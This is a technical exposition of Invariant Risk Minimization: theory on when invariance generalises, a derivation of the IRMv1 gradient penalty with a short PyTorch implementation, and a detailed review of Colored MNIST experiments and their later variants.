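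Their simulation closely matched the theory. With three invariant and six spurious features, the invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and adding the spurious ones raised it to 99.8% as long as their link to the label stayed the same. They trained with the penalised objective and tested on data with the spurious means reversed. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM. With more than six it came close to the invariant predictor, and in a few runs it did so at six. However, training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

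In slides for a talk on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that under the right assumptions the number of environments needed might grow only with the logarithm of d_e. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, proved this for a different method, using a model in which the spurious covariances vary at random between environments. The method splits the environments into small groups and, for each group in turn, keeps the largest set of directions whose covariance given the label is the same throughout the group.

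A spurious direction may match by chance in one environment but is unlikely to match in the next, so a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of d_e is enough. IRM still fails in this model with d_e environments or fewer. But the method that needs fewer environments assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, which is not true of X1 in the running example.

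### When two environments are enough

The results so far concern linear models. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped for a nonlinear version in which each new environment would again remove one degree of freedom, but they could not formulate the right condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues later constructed a nonlinear predictor that undermines this hope for the penalised objective.

Kamath and colleagues instead suppose that a parameter θ describes each environment, so that E_all is the family of distributions obtained by varying θ. They ask how smoothly the distribution must change with θ for invariance to carry over from some values to all of them.

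Invariance can fail to carry over to new environments even when the environments vary continuously. A counterexample uses the two-bit model, in which X1 disagrees with the label at a rate α and X2 at a rate β. As θ increases to 1/4, α stays at 0.1 while β rises from 0 to 0.3. Beyond 1/4, β stays at 0.3 and α rises. Both rates are continuous in θ. Someone with data from every environment with θ below 1/4 would correctly find that X1 is invariant there and predict 0.8·X1. But at θ = 0.9, X1 disagrees with the label 88% of the time.

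A stronger condition, analyticity, rules out such turns. A function is *analytic* if it equals a power series near every point, and its values on any small interval then determine it everywhere. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, θ ranges over a connected open set, and the probability of each input-label pair is an analytic function of θ. Then for almost any choice of two or more training environments, the predictors invariant in training are exactly those invariant across the whole family.

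The proof uses the fact that a representation of finitely many inputs sorts them into groups. It is invariant if the average label in each group does not depend on θ. If a group's average does depend on θ, this goes undetected in two training environments θ1 and θ2 only if the averages there are equal, which means that a certain analytic function of (θ1, θ2) is zero. This function is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many possible groups, so the pairs of environments for which any such dependence goes undetected also have measure zero.

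This is compatible with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where even d_e environments are too few, because the number of representations differs. With finitely many groupings, a random pair of environments is enough to rule out every bad one. A linear representation can use any of infinitely many directions, so once the environments are fixed, one can still pick a direction that happens to agree in all of them, such as p above. Kamath and colleagues have a version for infinite input spaces, but it requires a set of training environments with positive measure, which no finite set has. They do not know whether a finite number could be enough. The same requirement appears in their general result for the scalar version of IRM, even on finite spaces.

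The "almost any two" claim also requires knowing the distributions exactly. Two environments with nearly equal θ would be enough in theory, but the difference between their averages could be too small to detect in a sample.

### When the right predictors are known and the choice is still wrong

The remaining step, from an invariant predictor with low training risk to low risk everywhere, can also fail, as in the earlier example with risks of 0.47 and 0.47 + 0.09θ. In that example, the inputs X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the label is 1 or −1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and is otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. Kamath and colleagues choose the label probabilities so that, for every θ, the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone.

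With half the squared error as the loss, predicting 0.3·X has a risk of ½(1 − 0.09·E[X²]). The average of X1² is always 2/3, so the risk of 0.3·X1 is 0.47. The average of X2² is 2/3 − 2θ, so the risk of 0.3·X2 is 0.47 + 0.09θ. When θ is negative, the second predictor has the lower risk because X2 is less often 0 and so more often informative.

Suppose the training environments have θ = −0.1 and θ = −0.05. The summed risk is 0.9265 for X2 and 0.94 for X1, so the objective selects X2. As θ approaches 1/3, X2 becomes almost always 0. The selected predictor's risk then approaches 0.5, the risk of the null predictor, while the risk for X1 would have stayed at 0.47.

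More environments from the same family would not help. The family is analytic, so almost any two of its environments already identify the invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues also checked all 511 non-empty sets of input pairs by computer and found that no invariant predictor uses both inputs.

The causal argument doesn't settle the choice either, because the data fit two causal models equally well. X1 could be the cause of Y and X2 an effect whose equation changes with θ, or X2 could be the cause and X1 the effect. In both cases the average label given the cause is the same in every environment, so the interventions are valid. If X1 is the cause, future interventions could change X2 arbitrarily, so X1 is the safe choice, and if X2 is the cause, they could change X1 arbitrarily, so X2 is the safe choice.

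Kamath and colleagues point out that a stricter requirement, that the features and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment, would select X1 here. But no predictor can meet that requirement when label frequencies differ between environments, and in other problems only a constant predictor meets it. They conclude that the right kind of invariance depends on what one knows about future environments.

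## From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Because the exact problem is so hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. This loss is IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ·( d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1.0 )² ], summed over e in E_tr

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and the number 1.0 that multiplies its output is the *dummy classifier*. It leaves the prediction unchanged and serves only to let us differentiate the risk with respect to it. If this derivative is not zero in environment e, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the risk there, so 1.0 is not the best multiplier. The *penalty weight* λ sets how much nonzero derivatives count relative to the risk.

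IRMv1 differs from the exact objective in three ways. It replaces the constraint with a penalty, restricts the classifier to a single number, and uses samples in place of the true distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues derive it in several steps, some of which depart further from the exact objective than others.

### A price instead of a prohibition

The derivation starts from a loss that still contains both Φ and w:

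L(Φ, w) = Σ [ R^e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e) ]

D measures how far w is from being the best classifier on Φ in environment e, and is zero when w is the best. It should be differentiable so that gradient descent can reduce it.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty gives up exact invariance. The constraint excludes any predictor that violates it, while the penalty only raises that predictor's loss. A smooth penalty is flat at the predictors where it is zero, so a very small violation adds almost nothing to the loss. In the running example, starting from the rule Y = X1, the risk begins to fall as soon as X2 gets a little weight. The minimiser of the penalised loss therefore gives X2 some weight at every finite λ.

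### Why the distance to the best classifier is a bad penalty

Suppose the loss is squared error and w is a linear classifier on a vector of features. Least squares then gives the best classifier in each environment as a formula:

w_e = G_e⁻¹ E[Φ(X^e) Y^e], where G_e = E[Φ(X^e) Φ(X^e)ᵀ]

G_e is the matrix of average products between features, and the formula requires it to be invertible. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e.

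Arjovsky and colleagues show on the running example why this fails. They take the features X1 and c·X2 and the classifier w = (1, 0). The prediction is X1 whatever c is, but the representation is invariant only at c = 0, where it drops X2. For any other c, the best predictor is the regression on both inputs, with weights 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1). The classifier has to divide the second weight by c to undo the scaling, so the squared distance is

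(s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²)

As c shrinks towards zero, the penalty grows without limit. At c = 0, the second feature vanishes, (1, 0) is an optimal classifier, and the penalty drops to zero. Gradient descent would have to pass through arbitrarily large penalties to reach the right representation.

The penalty also falls as c grows, which wrongly rewards a representation for exposing more of X2. With w = (1, 0), it levels off for large c at (s/(s + 1))², or 0.83 at s = 10, and not at zero as Arjovsky and colleagues write, because the weight on X1 is still wrong.

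Invariant Risk Minimization reports that strong regularisation of the least-squares fit does not repair the penalty. In a small calculation at s = 10, adding 0.1 to the diagonal of G_e makes the penalty continuous. However, it still rises from almost zero at c = 0 to about 23 at c = 0.1 and then falls to 1.6 at c = 1, leaving a finite barrier around the solution.

### Multiplying out the inverse

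The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, which blows up when a feature is nearly zero. Multiplying both sides of the formula by G_e removes it and leaves the normal equations, G_e w_e = E[Φ(X^e) Y^e]. The new penalty measures how badly w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖ G_e w − E[Φ(X^e) Y^e] ‖²

In the example, G_e w is (s, cs) and E[Φ(X^e) Y^e] is (s, 2cs), so the penalty is c²s², a parabola in c with its minimum at c = 0. In general, D_lin is a polynomial in the features and w, and it is zero exactly when w is an optimal linear classifier.

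The price of this smoothness becomes visible next to a more direct measure, the amount by which the risk would fall if w changed to the best classifier. These are the values at s = 10:

| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Possible fall in risk | D_lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 9.09 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 9.09 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 9.09 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 9.09 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

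The risk could fall by the same amount for every nonzero c, because a classifier can always scale X2 back up. By that measure, a representation with c = 0.01 is no closer to invariance than one with c = 1, yet its D_lin is 10,000 times smaller. This happens because D_lin equals ‖G_e(w − w_e)‖², so an error in w adds little to D_lin when the corresponding feature has small values.

In *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, Khezeli, Blaas and Soboczenski (2021) start from counterexamples in which the IRMv1 penalty is arbitrarily small for representations that are not invariant. They propose a different penalty, also based on the matrix G_e.

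### Fixing the classifier

If training can change both Φ and w, it can shrink D_lin without changing the predictor or its risk, by multiplying every feature by a small number γ and dividing w by γ. This multiplies the penalty by γ².

In the running example, the ERM solution uses the features X1 and X2 with weights (0.0625, 0.9375), and its D_lin adds up to about 0.2 over the two training environments. If the same predictor is written with features a thousand times smaller and weights a thousand times larger, D_lin adds up to 0.0000002. Any predictor's penalty can be made arbitrarily small in this way, so minimising the loss over both Φ and w would return ERM's predictor.

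Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. For linear classifiers this excludes no predictor, because an invertible matrix can turn any non-zero w into any other, and applying the inverse matrix to Φ leaves the predictions unchanged. One can therefore choose a non-zero vector w̃ in advance and search only for a Φ on which w̃ is best in every environment. Shrinking Φ now shrinks the predictions too, which raises the risk.

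The size of w̃ is arbitrary, but the effect of a given λ depends on it. If the fixed classifier were 10 instead of 1, the features would have to be ten times smaller to give the same predictions, and the penalty would be a hundred times smaller. λ would then have to be a hundred times larger to give the same solution.

### Why one number is enough

If w̃ can be any non-zero vector, it can be (1, 0, …, 0), and the predictor then uses only the first feature. Arjovsky and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and resolve it with Theorem 4 of their paper, which covers linear representations and linear classifiers.

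A linear predictor multiplies the input by a vector of weights v. It is a linear invariant predictor if v = Φᵀw for some matrix Φ and some w that is the best linear classifier on Φ in every environment. Theorem 4 states that, when the risks are convex and differentiable, this holds if and only if

v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every environment e

where ∇R^e(v) is the gradient of the risk with respect to the input weights. The matrix Φ does not appear in this condition.

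The proof is geometric. For a fixed Φ, changing the classifier moves the input weights within the subspace spanned by the rows of Φ. A vector v has the lowest risk in that subspace exactly when the gradient at v is perpendicular to the subspace, because otherwise some step within it would lower the risk. Since v lies in the subspace, the gradient is perpendicular to v.

Conversely, suppose v is perpendicular to the gradient in every environment. Then any subspace that contains v and is perpendicular to all the gradients gives a suitable Φ. The line through v is always such a subspace, and it corresponds to a representation with the single row v and the classifier 1.

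So one can write every linear invariant predictor using one feature and a classifier fixed at 1.0. By the chain rule, the derivative of R^e(w·v) with respect to w at w = 1 is v · ∇R^e(v). Checking the full invariance condition therefore requires only one derivative per environment.

The proof also gives the other representations that elicit the same predictor. At v = (1, 0) in the running example, the gradient of half the squared error is (0, −s), which points along X2, so Φ must drop X2 and keep X1. At v = (0, 0) the gradient is (−s, −2s), and the only direction perpendicular to it is the combination X2 − 2X1, which also elicits the null predictor under the exact definition.

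These larger representations matter because Theorem 9, the guarantee for unseen environments, needs fewer environments when Φ has a higher rank. Arjovsky and colleagues stress that the theorem only needs a high-rank representation to exist, even if training searches over a single row. Suppose Y has ten causes and ten effects, and its noise is independent of the causes. The gradient at the true causal weights is then zero for every cause, so a representation that keeps all ten causes elicits the same predictor.

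Kamath and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear Φ. They prove that, for squared and logistic loss, the invariance constraint allows exactly the same predictors whether the classifier is linear on any number of features or just multiplies a single output by a number. If w is the best linear classifier on some features, rescaling w can't improve it, so 1 is the best multiplier for its output. Conversely, if 1 is the best multiplier for a single output, that output can be placed along any fixed direction in a space with more features, and the matching linear classifier there is also the best.

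The exact objective compares w with every function of the features, including nonlinear ones, while the scalar version compares it only with multiples of itself. Every predictor that satisfies the exact constraint also passes the scalar test, because scaling is one of the changes that the constraint considers. But a predictor can pass the scalar test and still violate the exact constraint, since a change other than scaling might lower its risk.

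### The running example, with numbers

For the predictor v1·X1 + v2·X2 and half the squared error as the loss, the derivative in an environment with noise variance s is

g(s) = s·[ v1² + 2·v1·v2 + 2·v2² − v1 − 2·v2 ] + v2²

This is a straight line in s. If it is zero at both s = 10 and s = 20, it is zero everywhere, so v2² = 0 and the bracket is zero too. With v2 = 0 the bracket reduces to v1² − v1, so v1 = 0 or v1 = 1. The only linear predictors that pass are therefore the null predictor and Y = X1. The exact definition accepts the same two, so in this example restricting the classifier to one number doesn't change which linear predictors pass.

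The table gives the derivative, summed penalty and summed risk for several predictors. The risks are half those in earlier sections because the loss is now half the squared error.

| Predictor | Derivative, s = 10 | Derivative, s = 20 | Summed penalty | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Null predictor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5·X1 | −2.5 | −5 | 31.25 | 18.75 |
| (20/21)·X2 | 0 | −0.91 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
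| ERM: 0.0625·X1 + 0.9375·X2 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

The coefficient 20/21 (0.952) is the best one for X2 at s = 10, so the derivative there is zero. At s = 20 the best coefficient is 40/41 (0.976), so scaling up the prediction made with 20/21 would lower the risk, and the derivative is −0.91. The shift in the best coefficient enters the loss through this derivative.

The ERM predictor has a far smaller penalty than 0.5·X1, although 0.5·X1 uses only the cause of Y. This is because the penalty measures how much rescaling the predictions would help, and ERM's predictions are already nearly the right size in both environments. X1 has a risk about 14 higher than the ERM predictor and a penalty only 0.17 lower, so its loss is lower only when λ exceeds about 82.

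Even then X1 is not the minimiser. At λ = 1,000 the best linear predictor has weights of about 0.88 on X1 and 0.29 on X2. Raising λ a thousandfold, to 1,000,000, reduces the weight on X2 only about ninefold, to about 0.033. That weight still shifts the prediction by about 33,000 in the environment that sets X2 to 10⁶.

Wang, He and Cui (2026) explain such leftovers in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* by expanding the penalty around zero. They consider a predictor with one feature X whose coefficient β is the product of two trained weights, as in a small two-layer network. The derivative is β(qβ − c), where q is the average of X² and c is the average of X·Y. For small β, the squared derivative is about c²β², which is fourth order in the trained weights.

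A second-order penalty, such as weight decay, can hold the coefficient at exactly zero once the penalty is strong enough. A fourth-order penalty is too flat near zero to do that, so the coefficient shrinks as λ grows but does not reach zero at any finite λ.

By this formula, the penalty is zero at both β = 0 and β = c/q, the best coefficient in that environment, and rises and then falls between them. For X2 alone, the penalty summed over the two environments is 0.82 at a coefficient of 20/21 and about 118 at a coefficient of 0.5. A stronger penalty therefore does not necessarily push a model steadily away from X2. In simulations with two-layer models and small neural networks, Wang and colleagues found that IRM's reliance on the misleading feature did not consistently rise or fall as λ increased.

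With more than one cause, the risk term has to select from a larger set of predictors. Suppose Y depends on ten independent causes, each of variance s, with weights γ, and X2 is again Y plus noise. The constraint across the two environments still forces the weight on X2 to zero, but it only requires the weights u on the causes to satisfy u · (u − γ) = 0. The solutions form a sphere, with the null predictor u = 0 and the true weights u = γ at opposite points. The other predictors on the sphere use only part of the causal information, and minimising the risk selects γ.

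The condition involves only the first derivative of the risk. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) classifies IRM as a method that matches gradients across environments but not second derivatives, and argues for matching both. Its error bound assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training ones. Matching second derivatives could be a disadvantage when that assumption fails. In the running example, the second derivative of the risk of w·X1 is s, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a method that required equal second derivatives would penalise the causal predictor.

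### Other losses and several outputs

For half the squared error, the derivative at w = 1.0 is exactly the violation of the normal equations for a single feature. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore rewrite D_lin as the squared derivative of the risk, which makes sense for any differentiable loss. (With the full squared error the derivative doubles, so the penalty is four times D_lin.)

For logistic loss with labels 0 and 1, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* works out what a zero derivative means. Writing o for the model's output and σ(o) = 1/(1 + e^(−o)) for the predicted probability of label 1, the condition in each environment is

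E[ o·Y ] = E[ o·σ(o) ]

So the labels and the predicted probabilities have to agree on average when each example is weighted by the model's output. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* obtains this condition by allowing only small adjustments to the output that are proportional to it, whereas the exact constraint allows adjustments by any function of the output.

A zero derivative at w = 1.0 shows that 1.0 is the best multiplier only if the risk is convex in w. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore offer the penalty as a measure of optimality for convex losses, and Rosenfeld and colleagues assume convexity when they treat a zero penalty as equivalent to satisfying the constraint. Squared and cross-entropy losses are convex in w even when Φ is a deep network, because w only multiplies the network's output, though they are still not convex in the parameters of Φ.

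If the model has several outputs, such as one score per class, Arjovsky and colleagues scale them all by a single multiplier, fixed at 1.0. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to this multiplier is a sum over the classes of E[ o_k·(p_k − y_k) ], where o_k is the score for class k, p_k is its predicted probability, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. An error in one class can therefore cancel an error in another. A stricter penalty gives each score its own multiplier and sums the squared derivatives, which prevents this cancellation.

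One can also keep the derivative condition as a constraint. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* does this in its sample-size analysis, minimising the risk over predictors whose penalty stays below a tolerance ε. In practice the penalised form remains standard. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline, with w fixed at 1.0.

### Estimating the penalty from a sample

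Training replaces each expectation with an average over a mini-batch, a small random sample from one environment. This gives an unbiased estimate of the risk but not of the squared derivative. The mini-batch derivative is the true derivative plus random noise, so its square overestimates the penalty, on average, by the variance of the noise.

The error can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two predictors. In the running example, each data point contributes a derivative with mean zero and variance s² for the predictor X1. With 100 data points per environment, the squared mini-batch derivative averages 1 at s = 10 and 4 at s = 20, for a total of 5 where the true penalty is 0. For the ERM predictor, the same calculation gives a total of about 0.72 where the true penalty is 0.17. The naive estimate would penalise the causal predictor X1 about seven times as heavily as the ERM predictor,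 which relies on X2.

Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias with two independent mini-batches from the same environment. They multiply the derivative from one by the derivative from the other. The two noise terms are independent with mean zero, so they cancel on average and leave the true square. The documentation for Marr Lab's *Trainer IRM*, a software implementation, suggests splitting one mini-batch into two halves, which has the same effect. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, it takes a few lines:

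```
scale = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)   # the dummy classifier

def irm_penalty(outputs, labels):               # one environment, random order
    loss = 0.5 * (scale * outputs - labels) ** 2
    even, odd = loss[::2].mean(), loss[1::2].mean()
    g_even, = torch.autograd.grad(even, scale, create_graph=True)
    g_odd,  = torch.autograd.grad(odd, scale, create_graph=True)
    return g_even * g_odd
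```

Setting `create_graph=True` keeps the derivatives differentiable, so that the penalty can be differentiated with respect to the parameters of Φ during training. The optimiser never updates `scale`, which stays at 1.0.

The formula in the 2019 paper differs slightly from this code. It pairs the examples of the two mini-batches, multiplies the derivatives within each pair, and sums over the b pairs. The expected value of that sum is b times the square of the true derivative, so λ must be b times smaller to give the same penalty. Multiplying the two averages, as the code above and the paper's own program do, is also less noisy. When the true derivative is zero, the product of the averages has a variance b times smaller than that of the average over pairs.

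The estimate is still noisy. For the predictor X1 at s = 20, two halves of 50 examples each give a product that averages zero but has a standard deviation of 8, and about half of the individual estimates are negative. The program that Arjovsky and colleagues print with their paper uses 10,000 examples in each of two environments. It multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

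## The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 by training a neural network on Colored MNIST, an image dataset to which they had deliberately added a misleading feature. Most later work on IRM reuses or varies this dataset, so the details of its construction matter.

### How the dataset works

Colored MNIST turns the grey digit images of MNIST into a two-class problem in four steps:

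1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y.
3. Copy Y into a colour bit, but flip the copy with probability p. The value of p is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

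The digit influences the label and the label influences the colour, so the digit corresponds to X1 in the running example and the colour to X2. Only step 3 differs between environments. The average label for a given digit is the same in every environment, so the test environment is a valid intervention even though it reverses the relationship between colour and label.

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) describe a version of the experiment based on the original code. They split 50,000 training images at random between the two training environments and keep 10,000 for the test environment. They shrink each image to 14 by 14 pixels, with one channel for red and one for green, and feed it to a small, three-layer fully connected network.

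The probabilities fix the accuracy of the simplest rules:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Read the digit perfectly | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Do the opposite of the colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |

With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, predicting the label from the colour alone is right 85% of the time. Adding the digit doesn't raise this accuracy, because when the two disagree, the colour favours its label by odds of about 5.7 to 1 (0.85 to 0.15), while the digit favours the other label by only 3 to 1. The most accurate rule for the pooled data therefore always follows the colour, and its accuracy in the test environment is 10%.

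The exact objective rules out predictors that use the colour. Among red images, the average label is about 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.9 in the second, so no single classifier on the colour is best in both. Among images of the digits 5 to 9, the average label is 0.75 in both. The best invariant predictor therefore uses only the digit.

The gradient penalty also distinguishes these predictors, but only weakly. Suppose the only inputs are the digit group and the colour, as in the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues. The best predictor for the pooled data has a summed cross-entropy of about 0.71 over the two environments, compared with 1.12 for the digit alone. Its IRMv1 penalty is about 0.0067, compared with zero for the digit. The digit rule therefore has the lower penalised loss only when λ exceeds about 62. Choe and colleagues set λ to 10,000 after a short warm-up.

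### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times and reported the mean accuracy with its standard deviation.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network behaved as expected from the benchmarks, but it must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels, because its training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than the 85% maximum for rules based on digit and colour.

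IRMv1's training accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. The gap between a model's training and test accuracy roughly indicates how much it still used the colour. If a model follows the colour on a share q of the images and reads the digit equally well in every environment on the rest, its accuracy drops by 75q points from training to test. The drop was 70.3 points for ERM, which implies a share of about 94%, and 3.9 points for IRMv1, which implies about 5%. Memorised training labels inflate both shares somewhat.

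The model trained on grey images receives no colour information, so its accuracy shows what this network achieves when it does not have to learn to ignore colour. It beat IRMv1 by about 6 percentage points in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this advantage as slight, but it is twelve times the difference between the grey-image model's training and test accuracy.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* also tests directly for invariance. The network outputs a single logit h for each image, the predicted log-odds of label 1. For each model, the paper plots the share of images with label 1 against h, with a separate curve for each environment. If the representation is invariant, the curves coincide, because images with the same h have the same average label in every environment. For a model that uses only the colour, the images with a high h are the red ones, and 80%, 90% and 10%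 of them have label 1 in the three environments, so the curves would lie far apart.

The curves for the IRMv1 model, including the one for the test environment, lay much closer together than those for the ERM model, but they separated at very high and very low values of h. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that a shortage of data caused the separation. Few images have extreme logits, so any method would estimate the small differences between environments there poorly from the training sample.

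A second possible explanation is the form of the penalty. For logistic loss, it is zero when the labels and the predicted probabilities have the same weighted average in each environment, whereas the plot shows every value of h separately. Curves that differ at the tails can therefore give zero penalty if the deviations cancel, even with unlimited data. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed a related problem in the same plot, where the curves did not always have the shape that a linear classifier on h can produce. They suggested that enforcing invariance for nonlinear classifiers might help.

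### What the design builds in

The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to ignore a feature that is more predictive than the right one, using only two training environments and no information about which feature to ignore. However, researchers have often tuned hyperparameters for this benchmark on the test environment, which can reveal that information. The result also depends on several properties of the dataset, which later experiments changed one at a time.

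**Heavy label noise.** Step 2 makes the colour more reliable than the digit. Without it, a perfect digit reader would be right every time, and ERM with enough data would learn to read digits. Choe and colleagues tested this version with the colours unchanged. ERM reached 92.7% in the test environment and IRMv1 only 91.0%, although IRMv1 trained for 10,000 steps, twenty times as many as usual. The model trained on grey images reached 97.9%, so the colour still lowered ERM's accuracy, and IRMv1 didn't close the gap.

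They also kept the label noise and weakened the correlation between colour and label, with p = 0.45 and p = 0.35 in training. IRMv1 matched the grey model's accuracy of 71.6%, while ERM reached 61.6%.

This ERM result has a different cause from the original one. With these probabilities, the odds that the colour indicates the correct label are only 1.5 to 1, so the best rule for the pooled data always follows the digit, and it would score 75% in the test environment. ERM's training accuracy was 81.5%, well above the best achievable from digit and colour together. ERM failed because it overfitted a limited sample, which is also why it can fail on cows and camels.

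The environments can show that the colour is unreliable only because p differs between them. Choe and colleagues kept the average p at 0.2 and varied the difference between the two training values. When the difference is zero, the colour looks as dependable as the digit, just as X2 would look as dependable as X1 if s did not vary.

IRMv1 did better than ERM whenever there was any difference, and better than chance when the difference was at least 0.05. Its test accuracy kept rising with the difference and came close to the grey model's 70.6%. A larger difference helps because the penalty on a colour-based predictor grows roughly with the square of the difference.

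Adding environments within the same range did not improve accuracy. With p spread between 0.1 and 0.3, IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. Choe and colleagues suggest that accuracy may decline as neighbouring environments become more alike, though they don't consider the differences significant.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can also drop dramatically when the spurious feature is strongly tied to the label.

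The label noise is exactly 25% in every environment, so the digit predicts the label equally well in each. Real annotators would be unlikely to produce such uniform noise. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that IRM should tolerate small departures from invariance because its solution changes smoothly with the data. Choe and colleagues tested this by giving the two training environments different noise rates that averaged 25%, while keeping p at its original values of 0.2 and 0.1.

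When the label-noise rates of the training environments differed by 5 points, IRMv1 scored 70.4% in the test environment, compared with 66.2% when the rates were equal. At a difference of 10 points, the digit's reliability varied exactly as much as the colour's, and accuracy was close to 50%. At larger differences, accuracy fell towards that of ERM. So IRMv1 relies on whichever feature is more stable across the training environments, and that feature is the colour when the label noise varies more than the colour's reliability does.

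Each environment contains the same mix of digits and therefore of labels. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, as a result, methods that match the feature distribution separately for each label could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. The dataset therefore cannot show any advantage of IRM over them.

IRM also relies on the equal mix. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes three variants in which the training environments differ in something besides p. In the first, they have different proportions of the two digit classes; in the second, of particular digits within each class; and in the third, of two versions of each colour. A number between 0 and 0.5 sets how much the environments overlap. At 0, they have no digits, or no versions of the colours, in common.

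When the overlap was small, IRM never did better than random guessing in 340 random combinations of settings at each level. A version of risk extrapolation that penalises the variance of the risks did better than chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of its trials in the three variants. These rates are low, so the benchmark became hard for both methods.

The overlap clause in the definition of invariance suggests why IRM fails here. If the first environment contains only the digits 0 to 4 and the second only 5 to 9, the network can tell from the digit which environment an image comes from. It can then predict the label from colour with 80% confidence in one environment and 90% in the other. As with the photographs that carry a date in only one country, the environments share no representation values to compare, so the constraint doesn't stop the network from using colour.

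Arjovsky and colleagues knew which environment each image belonged to because they had made the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) removed this information in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* and obtained better results. Their method trains an ordinary ERM model, sorts the training images into two groups so that the IRMv1 penalty of this fixed model is as large as possible, and then trains a new model with IRM on the two groups.

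On Colored MNIST, the ERM model relies almost entirely on colour. The split that most clearly exposes this reliance puts the images whose colour matches their label in one group and the rest in another. Following the colour is then right 100% of the time in the first group and 0% in the second, compared with 80% and 90% in the original training environments. The digit stays invariant under this split, predicting the label 75% of the time in both groups, because the errors in the colour are independent of the errors in the label.

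Creager and colleagues conclude that the original environments are not the most informative ones for learning to ignore colour. But their method depends on the first model having learned the wrong feature, which the heavy label noise ensures here. If the first model had learned to read digits, the same procedure would sort the images by whether the digit matches the label, and the digit would look like the spurious feature.

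The original experiment has two classes. Choe and colleagues also built versions with five and ten, giving each class its own colour. The grey model did equally well in all of them, but IRMv1 got worse as the number of classes increased.

| Classes | ERM, test | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, test | Grey model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6% | 71.4% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 82.2% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
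| 10 | 39.2% | 83.4% | 58.6% | 71.9% |

With 25% label noise, a network that reads only the digit can reach at most 75% accuracy. A training accuracy above 80% therefore means that the network either still used the colour or had memorised labels, which suggests what went wrong. Choe and colleagues gave each class score its own multiplier in the penalty, and they suspect that the penalty weakens when it sums squared derivatives over many outputs.

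In slides for a workshop talk on the paper, Choe and colleagues describe the original experiment as "largely proof-of-concept". They add that IRM in general needs training environments that differ a good deal from one another, but that ERM may work just as well on data that diverse.

### One test environment is not enough

The 2019 experiment measured success in a single test environment, with p = 0.9, and most later papers did the same. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues showed in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) that this can make a predictor look invariant when it is not. They compared IRMv1 with two later methods. IRM Games gives each environment its own classifier and averages their predictions. Fishr penalises differences between environments in how much the loss gradients vary. At p = 0.9, IRM Games came first, Fishr second and IRMv1 last. In environments with p below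 0.4, the order reversed.

They therefore proposed testing each model in 19 environments, with p = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, and reporting two numbers. One is the average accuracy. The other is the accuracy gap, the difference between the best and the worst environment. An invariant predictor should have a high average and a gap close to zero. These are their results with the training procedure of the original experiment, averaged over ten runs:

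| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on grey images | 73.39% | 0.32 |
| ERM | 49.19% | 90.72 |
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 3.43 |
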